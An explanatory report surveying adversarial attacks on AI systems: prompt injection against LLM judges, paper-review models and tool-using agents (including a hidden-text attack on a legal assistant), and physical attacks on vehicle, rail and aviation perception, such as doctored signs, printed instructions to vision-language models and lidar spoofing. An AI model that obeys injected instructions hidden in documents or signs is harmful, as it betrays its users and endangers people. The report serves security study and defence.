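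Shi and colleagues achieved higher rates by using gradients to calculate the injected text, much as attackers do with images. Their evaluator had to choose the best of several answers to a question, and the attacker controlled one answer without knowing the others. They optimised the text to win wherever the answer stood in the list and still read fairly naturally. Average success rates on four open models were between 89 and 99 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the best hand-written injections. The test questions came from two standard collections, MT-Bench and LLMBar. Text optimised on the open model Llama-3-8B also worked 88 percent of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 percent on GPT-4. The study dates from 2024, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026.

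Crude text can also work. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with a sentence before each paper that praised or condemned it and asked for matching scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 94 percent of the papers positively without the sentence, 100 percent with the praise and none with the condemnation. The fall to zero is the stronger evidence, because the model already approved of nearly every paper. Three models hardly reacted, but they often gave ratings that were not on the conference's scale. Keuper speculated that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate.

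Newer models differ widely on the same task. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a doctored font to hide an instruction in 898 conference papers, so that human readers saw something harmless such as a copyright notice. Among the papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the scores of 76 percent with Gemini-3-Flash, 9.5 percent with GPT-5.4, and between 9 and 13 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the conference. These figures count any increase. The share of papers that reached a score of 8 was 71 percent with Gemini-3-Flash and only 1.8 percent with GPT-5.4. The main comparison used a single blunt instruction, so a more carefully written one might have worked better on the resistant models.

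### Newer models and repeated attempts

Most other figures from 2026 concern agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6 percent of attacked runs. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. An injection can also spoil an agent's work without taking control of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 8.4 percent, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent under attack.

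In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report lower success rates from a public competition they organised with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

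An attack that usually fails can still succeed if it is repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which one strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. Some targets must therefore have been much harder to attack than others.

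Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5, one of its strongest models of 2026, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. That is evidence of progress, but a court or law firm cannot work out from a ranking how often an attack on its own system would succeed.

### What determines the damage

The harm from an injection depends on whether anything screens the material before the model reads it, and on what the system lets the model do with its output.

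Screening works best before software reduces a document to plain text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) found in *CrackedPDFs* that a detector given only the extracted text missed many hidden instructions. Extraction removes the evidence that the text was invisible. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure correctly classified 95.9 percent of a balanced test set. However, the researchers generated all the files themselves and did not claim that the detector would do as well on real documents.

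The environment a model runs in can affect an attack's success as much as the model itself. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

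If a model can only return a score, hidden text can only make that score wrong, although that may be serious if someone relies on it. An attacker can do much more with a model that has access to email or files. David C advised developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools would allow. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested this kind of access in legal work. Successful injections made agents send privileged emails to the wrong people, insert damaging admissions into filings and conceal judges' conflicts of interest. Indirect attacks succeeded 58.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its developer's own agent software.

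Even a model that only writes answers can cause harm if other software acts on them. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a test of Vincent, vLex's legal research assistant. A user uploaded a document found online that contained a fake witness quotation in white text on a white background, with web-page code inside the quotation. When the user asked Vincent to list the document's direct quotations, it repeated the fake one, including the code. The user's browser ran the code as part of Vincent's page and covered the screen with a fake login form that would have sent any password to the attacker.

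No check had removed the hidden text, and the browser treated the model's answer as code. The quotation did not need to give Vincent an order, because the user had asked Vincent to repeat quotations. Displaying the model's output as plain text is a conventional remedy for the browser's part in the attack, but the confusion inside the model has no such remedy.

PromptArmor, a security company, reported the weaknesses to vLex, which fixed them before PromptArmor published its report, *CaseBreak*, in December 2025. The report originally warned of "remote code execution", a term that can suggest control of vLex's servers. The current version clarifies that the code ran in the user's browser, and that the test found no way to run code on vLex's servers or to extract one client's data from another's account.

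## Can an attack on its perception make a self-driving car crash?

The two demonstrations that made this question famous tested different things. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues filmed the stickered stop sign from a moving car and ran the video through an image classifier, which read the sign as a speed limit in most frames. The classifier did not control the car, so the experiment established only a component error. Tencent's 2019 demonstration used a complete vehicle, the Tesla that veered when stickers on the road misled its lane-keeping system. That comes much closer to a system failure, although an attentive driver could have taken over the steering.

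*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes a third early test, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. The researchers had no access to the system's internals. They measured what the car recognised, not how it drove in response.

Researchers have since found many other ways to deceive a car's perception, the part of the system that turns sensor readings into a description of the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys dozens. One team used a round mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Another lit signs with flickering LEDs, which produced stripes in the camera's picture that people at the roadside couldn't see. A third made patches that show up only in a car's headlights at night. In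 *Beyond the Glow*, glowing markers on the road made lane-detection models fail at rates from about a third to 100%, and tests on a device running Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, confirmed the risk.

Most of these results concern a model rather than a moving car. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, traces how an error in perception can lead to a crash. For example, an object that distorts a camera's distance estimate causes a collision or sudden braking only if the car uses that estimate to avoid obstacles and the error persists at close range.

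Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a toy car that sent its video to a server and received driving commands in return. Slight changes to the images cut the share of objects that the detector found from 68 to 15 percent, but the researchers measured the effect of these changes only on the detector, not on the car's driving. The car ran through stop signs in other runs, when they delayed or dropped messages between it and the server. A delay of 150 milliseconds was enough to make it miss all three signs on the track.

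### Complete driving agents in a simulator

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how errors in perception affected the car's movements. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and its Leaderboard, a competition to which research groups submit complete driving agents. An agent consists of the models, controllers and any hand-written rules between the sensors and the pedals. The team attacked three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, exactly as submitted. All three use cameras but not lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

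The attacker in this study has white-box access to the agent's camera model but doesn't know how the rest of the agent works and can't alter its code or GPS signal. The attacker can place one printed patch on the road, a sign or a building. Wong and colleagues used gradients to calculate some patches to make the car stop and others to make it leave its lane.

The stopping attack worked against all three agents. On a straight road, each car stopped at the patch and failed to complete its route. The patch had to account for changes in colour and resolution between the patch and the camera. Against TCP, neither random noise nor a patch calculated without the lighting correction had any effect. The attack was easier in the simulation than it would be on a real street, because the team turned off the effects of light and shadow on the patch.

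The steering attack changed the models' predictions without sending the cars off course. The models in TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through, and a controller turns these into steering movements. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a rule overrides them and the car steers towards the target instead. On the straight road, a patch made TCP's model predict waypoints to the left, in the opposing lane, but the steering commands did not follow them. On a right-hand bend, patches made the models in both agents predict too weak a turn, but both cars took the bend normally.

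To find out what had protected the cars, the researchers bypassed the models and commanded a constant left turn. The cars still stayed in their lanes. When they disabled TCP's rules, the patch pushed that car out of its lane. NEAT's car stayed on course even without the rules, probably because of its controller. For TCP, the GPS rule alone makes a steering attack impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town.

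A fooled model therefore led to a driving failure in every stopping test, but in none of the reported steering tests on TCP and NEAT as submitted. The sample is small, with three agents and two stretches of road, and to the team's knowledge nobody uses these agents in real vehicles. It does show that an attack's success rate against a model is little use for predicting how the car will behave unless someone also tests the software around the model. The result also depends on the attacker's aim, because the rules checked whether the car was heading in the right direction and so did not catch needless stops.

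### Signs and memory in commercial cars

Manufacturers keep their software secret, so an outsider has to calculate attack patterns on substitute models and transfer them to commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS security conference of February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works on four borrowed or rented cars from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the companies, they did not reveal which four cars they tested, only that they chose them from five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

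The team reproduced three published methods for using stickers to hide a sign from a car, one of them from Eykholt and colleagues. They calculated each sticker pattern on two substitute models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute model. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.

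Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every doctored speed-limit sign. Published transfer rates were a poor guide in both directions. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported for transfer between models. But one of the two successes used the method from Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred less than 20 percent of the time in its original tests. The same method failed to hide the stop sign from this car in all three runs when it was used with the other substitute model.

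While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its position, however long that takes. The researchers parked each car, displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still registered the sign.

This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each chance with probability p. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. To plant a false sign, it has to work only once. If the chances are independent, the probabilities are:

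hiding a sign: pⁿ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time on each succeeds overall in only 35 percent of approaches, while a fake sign that works 10 percent of the time on each succeeds in 65 percent. Real chances are not independent, because successive camera images resemble one another, but the direction of the effect is the same. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even with white-box access.

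But memory cannot explain the whole result. All six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed on the one car without memory, while the car that two of them worked on had it. Differences between the models in the cars and the substitute models probably mattered too. The study counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the car's display, and did not test whether a car drove through a junction.

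False signs deserve more attention because the hiding attacks mostly failed. Gupta and Passerone describe "phantom" attacks, in which an electronic display shows an image of a pedestrian or speed limit sign to make a car brake hard or drive too fast. A car that stores the signs it detects could keep following a phantom speed limit after the display is turned off.

### Printed instructions and vision-language models

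The attacks so far make a model misread an object. Some newer experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and can answer questions about a scene. Developers hope these models will cope with unusual situations that a conventional system has not encountered. The models can also read text in images, so an attacker can try a form of indirect prompt injection by printing instructions on a sign.

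*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four systems. The attacker can put up readable text where the camera will see it, and can try out signs on the same vision-language model beforehand, but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. A language model proposed short instructions, using failed attempts to improve later ones. A search program then chose the best combination of wording and colours, testing each candidate on several images so that the sign would work from different viewpoints.

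In the driving scenario, a car waits at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. DriveLM, a research system, gives a vision-language model pictures from six cameras and prompts it with a chain of questions about the scene, ending with what the car should do. Without an attack, the model's output is to brake. The attacker wants the car to drive on or turn into the pedestrians' path.

The two drone scenarios work in a similar way. In one, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, where the attacker has put up a sign. In the other, police send a drone to look for a missing patrol car, and the attacker labels an ordinary car so that the drone's system, CloudTrack, will follow it instead.

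Finally, the team ran a physical test with a miniature robotic car. A second robotic car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed their signs and placed them on or beside the second car, in good and poor light. In all the tests, they compared two models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and InternVL, a smaller open model that can run on a vehicle's own computer.

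The table gives the percentage of images for which each model chose the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers ran the first three tests on images they had not used to design the signs.

| Test by Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Following the wrong car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
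| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Miniature car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

On the images used to design the signs, the rates for GPT-4o were similar, including the widely reported 81.8 percent for DriveLM. For unsafe drone landings, Burbano and colleagues reported a rate of 68.1 percent in the first version of the paper and 72.8 percent in the current one. They also ran the landing scenario in a simulator where the model's choices guided the drone. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the other roof in 92 percent of flights when the sign was placed there.

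GPT-4o drove better than InternVL without an attack, but it followed the instructions on the attack signs more often. The researchers attribute this to its better ability to read text. InternVL made many of the same mistakes with no sign present, so the signs account for a smaller part of its error rate. In DriveLM, they raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

In the miniature-car test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to go ahead. It described much of the scene correctly and drew the wrong conclusion, whereas the classifier in the 2018 stop sign case mislabeled the sign itself.

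Writing an order on a piece of cardboard was often not enough to change the AI's decision. In two early trials with plainly worded signs, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians, though one of those signs worked after a slight change of colours. In the landing test on GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 72.8 percent. Poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3 percent of the time, even with optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which could make an attack less obvious to passers-by.

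None of this shows that a commercial robotaxi would obey such a sign. The 81.8 percent comes from answers about still photographs in a public dataset, and no full-sized car moved. The models were general-purpose products without special training for driving, and Burbano and colleagues left models with such training to later work. Their attacker also knew the operator's instructions to the model. Most importantly, nothing in these tests checked the model's answer before it became a command. In CARLA, simple rules and controllers overrode models that were fooled just as thoroughly, and a robotaxi company would have good reason to include a rule against driving into an obstacle that its sensors can detect.

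But a robotaxi can't just ignore text, because it has to respond to temporary signs and to road workers directing traffic by hand. The researchers point out that filtering out all writing would make it worse at this. The study is most relevant to vehicles in which a vision-language model makes the final decision. Burbano and colleagues justify their choice of models by noting that several commercial drone controllers can already run them, so small drones may be exposed sooner than taxis. The lead author made a broader claim in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), that the attack "could be a real threat to embodied AI", meaning robots and vehicles that AI controls.

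### False distances and tape on the sensors

An attacker can also falsify an object's distance without changing how the system identifies it. Some vehicles and many robots judge distance with stereo cameras, which are two cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. The shift is larger for nearer objects.

A repeating pattern makes it hard to tell which points in the two pictures match. Suppose an object 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the pictures and has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it gets a shift of 15 or 25 pixels, and the pictures fit almost as well as they do with the correct match. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so the software may place the object 13.3 or 8 metres away.

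The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team and researchers at two Japanese universities found this weakness in both conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi noted that hard braking could endanger the traffic behind, and that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

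Not every repeating pattern distorts a stereo system's distance estimate. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a system estimated a simple repeated patch 7 metres from the cameras to be 7.1 metres away, so the attacker may have to design the pattern more carefully. Making an obstacle disappear is more dangerous. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage covering that hides an object from a stereo system by blending it into the background. In a full set of driving perception software, the covering led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

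Attackers might also tamper with the sensor itself. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. It requires a specific kind of tape over a car's camera or lidar. Laskov argued that owners rarely check their sensors for tape. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), scratches on a camera lens made other vehicles seem up to 32 percent nearer or 36 percent farther away.

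Tampering with a car's sensor in this way affects everything it detects, so the attacker does not have to predict where the car will go. But the attacker has to reach each car in person, whereas a doctored sign is visible to every passing car. Someone who can touch the car unobserved could also sabotage it in older ways.

### Do other sensors catch the error?

Defenders of self-driving cars object that many of these attacks deceive a single sensor, while a car with several can compare their readings. Combining the readings is called sensor fusion. There is good evidence for this objection. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in vehicles with several kinds of sensor. In a simple attack on lidar, an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to make it detect an object that isn't there. This had worked against software that relied on lidar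 alone, but it failed when Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried it on systems that combined lidar with a camera.

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that took the camera into account. A camera shows another car's direction clearly but its distance less reliably. The attacker therefore places false laser points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, but nearer or farther away. The camera shows a car in that direction, the lidar detects one at the false distance, and the two readings appear consistent. They called this the frustum attack, after the widening region of space behind each part of a picture. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it worked against six types of perception software, three of which combined both sensors, and got past three specialised defences. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022)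 explains that the attack can shift a car's apparent position by several metres.

Some attacks do not need lasers. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors to add false obstacles to lidar readings or hide real ones. This caused hazardous driving in Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles. Gupta and Passerone also cite work by Yulong Cao and colleagues, who used 3D-printed objects to attack the camera and the lidar at the same time.

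*SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, includes a simulation in which a car's camera and lidar both report the same imaginary object. The attack combines infrared light aimed at the camera with false lidar signals. The review concludes that attackers can exploit "the very redundancy meant to ensure safety", because a system has more confidence in an object that two sensors confirm. It also names the lack of real-world testing as a gap in the field. On a road, an attacker would have to deceive both sensors of a moving car at the same moment and in matching positions.

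Combining sensors makes an attack harder, but not impossible. How much it helps depends on which sensor the software gives the most weight when the sensors disagree. If that is the lidar, fooling the camera may have little effect, but a successful attack on the lidar can have a large one.

Fusion also protects some decisions better than others. Lidar and radar can confirm that there is a vehicle ahead, but they can't read the number on a speed-limit sign or the words on a poster. The car has to check those against something else, such as a map or the behaviour of other traffic. A car that would easily detect a truck ahead may therefore still act on a false speed limit.

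### Malicious use on public roads

None of these studies and reviews documents a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. Researchers doctored the signs and projected the patterns, mostly in simulators, an empty car park, a university corridor and a closed test facility. Gupta and Passerone mention two well-known crashes, but both were accidents. One was a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and in the other a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Alvaro Cardenas, who helped lead the work on printed signs, said its purpose was to build defences "before those weaknesses are exploited".

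Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards. The attacker might peel off a sticker or, as Burbano and colleagues suggest, show the text on a display and then delete it. If a striped fence can make a car brake by accident, an investigator who finds only a record of the wrong distance may not be able to tell whether anyone caused the error deliberately.

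## How exposed are trains and aircraft?

Railways and airlines use learned models mainly to inspect, forecast and advise. The decisions that keep vehicles apart are still made by people and by conventional software, which follows fixed rules or tables that engineers can check. Both industries are therefore less exposed than self-driving cars to attacks on models. However, they are easy to disrupt in other ways, because some of the radio signals they depend on carry no proof of who sent them.

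### Learned models on the railway

Track inspection is a well-developed use of AI. Cameras on trains or drones photograph the line, and a model looks for cracked rails or missing fasteners, the clips that hold a rail in place. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (October 2026), a survey, lists one system with 99 percent accuracy on images of rail and wheel defects and another with 98 percent precision in finding missing fasteners in drone pictures. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, so it does not measure how many missing fasteners the model overlooked. Accuracy can mislead when defects are rare. If one picture in 100 shows a defect, a model that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate.

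Railways also use learned models to forecast maintenance and plan traffic. A forecasting model uses measurements such as vibration or temperature to estimate when a part will fail. A planning model predicts delays and may suggest which of two trains should wait. Both models normally only advise staff.

Obstacle detection on driverless trains is still mostly being tested. Driverless metros have run for decades without learned models, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep most people and objects off the track. On an open line, a driverless train would have to recognise a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing. *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System* (2024) describes earlier learned detectors as fragile in complex surroundings and dependent on extensive hand labelling. Its training data includes extra pictures made by cutting objects out of other photographs and pasting them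 into railway scenes.

Signalling, route setting and the automatic enforcement of speed limits remain with conventional equipment.

### Interlocking and the stopped train

Interlocking is the logic that prevents conflicting routes. When a dispatcher wants to send a train from a platform onto the main line, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is empty, that no other route crosses this one, and that the points, the movable rails at each junction, are in the right position. It then locks the points before allowing the signal to turn green. If another dispatcher requests a crossing route meanwhile, the interlocking blocks it. Early interlockings used metal bars, and later ones used electrical relays. Modern ones use computers, but they still follow fixed rules that do not come from training.

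If an attacker fooled a traffic-planning model into sending two trains through one junction at the same time, the interlocking would hold one of them at a red signal, so the error would cause a delay instead of a collision. This protection depends on the planning model being unable to bypass the interlocking and on the track sensors correctly reporting which sections are occupied.

Railway engineers also design equipment so that most faults stop the train. A signal that loses its connection shows red or counts as red, and a train's air brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe falls. A stopped train is usually in a safe state (a condition a system can fall back to without harm) because the signals keep other trains away from it. Exceptions include a stop inside a burning tunnel and a long wait that leads passengers to climb down onto the track.

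Reaching the safe state takes distance, though. A train with speed v and deceleration a needs

v² / 2a

to stop. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, that is about 1,400 metres. An obstacle detector on such a train would have to recognise a car from more than a kilometre away, when it fills only a small part of the picture. An attack that hid the car until the train was close would therefore be dangerous even if the detector recognised it in the end.

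The opposite attack, which makes a detector report an obstacle that isn't there, would stop the train. A stopped train blocks the trains behind it, and several false stops at once can halt traffic across a busy network.

### Tests of rail vision

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) estimated the risk for driverless freight trains on open lines. It found that cameras alone could be safe enough if the train combined at least three independent detection modules. For example, suppose each module misses one obstacle in 100, and the train brakes if any of the three reports one. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, so all three modules will miss only one obstacle in a million.

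An attacker can make the modules more likely to miss an obstacle together, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools others. If a pattern that reliably fools one module also fools each of the other two half the time, all three will miss the obstacle in about a quarter of cases. The assessment recommended checking the network for adversarial examples beforehand, but it used the term to mean pairs of similar natural images of which the network recognises only one, such as images of two similar vehicles on a level crossing. That check finds accidental weaknesses, and the risk figures do not include deliberate attacks.

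*Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) comes closer to an attack. It tested a model that marks the rails in pictures taken from the front of a train. A search program combined ordinary image disturbances and adjusted their strength, using the model's errors to find combinations that caused worse ones. The search was meant to find failures before the model went into use, but it needed no gradients or knowledge of the network's design, so an attacker with black-box access could do something similar.

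Other researchers have carried out white-box attacks on an object detector using images from a rail dataset. They could make the detector miss objects or mistake them for something else. Both this study and the search for image disturbances were tests on images. Neither involved placing a doctored object beside a real track or testing how the error would affect a train's braking, so the evidence is weaker than for cars, where researchers have at least attacked complete driving systems in simulation.

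Evidence about attacks on inspection models is even scarcer. An attacker who wanted to hide a missing fastener from the camera would have to go to the track and change how it looked, and someone standing there with tools could do more direct damage. Poisoning the training images would work from a distance and could affect many miles of line. Even then, the model would have to keep missing the defect, and a later inspection or a track worker might still find it.

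### The radio-stop sabotage in Poland

In August 2023, people used radio transmitters to stop trains in several parts of Poland without attacking any AI system. Polish trains had an emergency function called radio-stop, which applied the brakes when a train received a certain analogue radio signal. The Polish computer emergency team explained in The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) that the function allowed any train or railway post to stop all trains within a small radius. The signal had no encryption or authentication, so train equipment could not distinguish a railway worker's signal from one sent by anyone else.

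*Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, from the Ukrainian transport news portal CFTS, gives the railway's account of the largest incident. More than 20 trains stopped around the north-western city of Szczecin at about 23:30 on 25 August, and traffic resumed at about 02:00. Trains later stopped in other regions too. According to RFE/RL's *Poland Investigates Disruptions To Train Traffic To Ukraine*, signals in the north-east halted five passenger trains and one cargo train, and police arrested two men on 27 August.

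The motive is less clear than the method. Some of the transmissions included the Russian national anthem, and The Record quotes a senior Polish security official as saying the saboteurs acted in support of Russia. Poland's railways were carrying weapons to Ukraine at the time. But one of the two suspects was reportedly a police officer, and Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a leading cybersecurity website's view that the incidents were most likely a prank.

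The railway said that passengers were in no danger and that the attack affected only train movements, as one would expect when an attacker triggers a safe state. In the terms used for attacks on models, a false input caused a loss of availability. A better model would not have helped, because the brakes responded correctly to the signal they received. Poland promised to move to mostly encrypted and authenticated digital radio by 2025.

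Ordinary computer intrusions were also common. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* cites official figures of 28 successful intrusions and 72 attempts across the Polish transport sector between 1 January and 24 August 2023. The most serious intrusion disabled Olsztyn's traffic-control and ticket systems for several weeks, far longer than the radio signals stopped any train.

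More recent sabotage has been cruder and more dangerous. Michigan Public's *Russia's hybrid warfare rattles Poland and NATO* (2026) describes an explosion that damaged a Polish railway line. Local authorities attribute the explosion to Russia. A train driver saw the damage just in time to stop, but a driverless train would have needed another way to detect it.

### Learned models in aviation

Aviation also uses learned models mainly for tasks such as forecasting maintenance, where staff can check the result. Conventional certified software still handles flight control, navigation and collision avoidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, reports that engineers have fitted learned software into the existing approval process for a few less critical functions, such as reading runway signs. The usual testing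 methods are not sufficient for the most critical functions.

Vision-based landing systems, which use a camera and a model to find the runway, are being tested. Many airports guide aircraft with an instrument landing system, which sends radio beams along the approach. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a collection of runway images for training models, notes that this equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and that in good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance. A vision-based system could work without ground equipment and help a pilot flying alone. Its successor, *LARD 2.0* (2026), describes systems tested in flight or in simulators that cover much of the landing process, from detecting the runway to guiding the aircraft. According to the paper, landing by vision alone is technically feasible, but most of this work used private data or images from a single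 simulator.

Speech tools for air traffic control are at a similar stage. They turn radio speech into text, so that software can fill in a controller's display or warn that a pilot has repeated an instruction incorrectly. In principle, an attacker could fool these tools with altered recordings like those that have made a speech-recognition program transcribe a sentence nobody had spoken. But there is little public evidence of how this would work over a noisy aviation radio channel. An impostor with a suitable transmitter could also simply speak a false instruction to the pilot, because the channel is open.

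Collision avoidance is where learned models have come closest to making a critical decision. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS, the system in most large airliners, follows hand-written rules. It projects the paths of two aircraft and, if they will pass too close, issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb, descend, or limit a climb or descent.

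The newer system, ACAS X, uses a large table instead. Engineers defined a heavy penalty for a near-collision and smaller penalties for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The table is not a neural network, and engineers can read every entry. Researchers have studied using neural networks to compress the table.

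### Why an aircraft has no immediate safe state

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for help. If a landing system fails, the crew can break off the approach, climb and try again, or fly to another airport, but each option requires height, fuel and time. Switching off a faulty component doesn't by itself make the aircraft safe, because the pilots still have to do whatever the component was doing.

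Aircraft collision avoidance leaves the least time to react, because it works mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. A missing advisory may let two aircraft collide, and a false one may send an aircraft into the path of another. The system therefore has no output that is safe in every situation, whereas an unnecessary red signal on a railway usually only causes a delay.

Aviation compensates with layers of protection. Flight rules assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic, controllers keep aircraft apart, and the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, acts only if both have failed. But the layers can conflict. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory. Procedures now give the advisory priority, and once a controller hears that a crew is following one,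 the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. This prevents such conflicts, but it also means a crew would normally follow a false advisory even if the controller could see no danger.

### Attacks on runway detection

In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), Li, Angelov and colleagues tested seven attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, on models that estimate an aircraft's position and orientation relative to a runway. They used the LARD images, with a test set of 2,221 synthetic images and 103 frames from real landings. For each image, the models estimated six quantities, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch and roll, and the researchers averaged the errors.

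Their main aim was to build a more resistant model. They used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without exchanging their images, and trained the model on both clean and attacked images. The table shows its average error.

| Test images | Error without attack (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Real landings | 26.3 | 29.0 |

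The attacks raised the defended model's error by 1.9 percentage points on synthetic images and 2.7 points on real ones. The other models had larger errors even without an attack, and Li and colleagues report that the attacks significantly reduced those models' accuracy. However, the defended model had an advantage because the researchers used the same attack methods in training and testing.

Without any attack, the defended model's error was 6.8 points higher on frames from real landings than on synthetic images, a larger difference than the attacks caused. The two sets show different airports, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that moving from synthetic to real images is at least as serious a problem for this model as the attacks.

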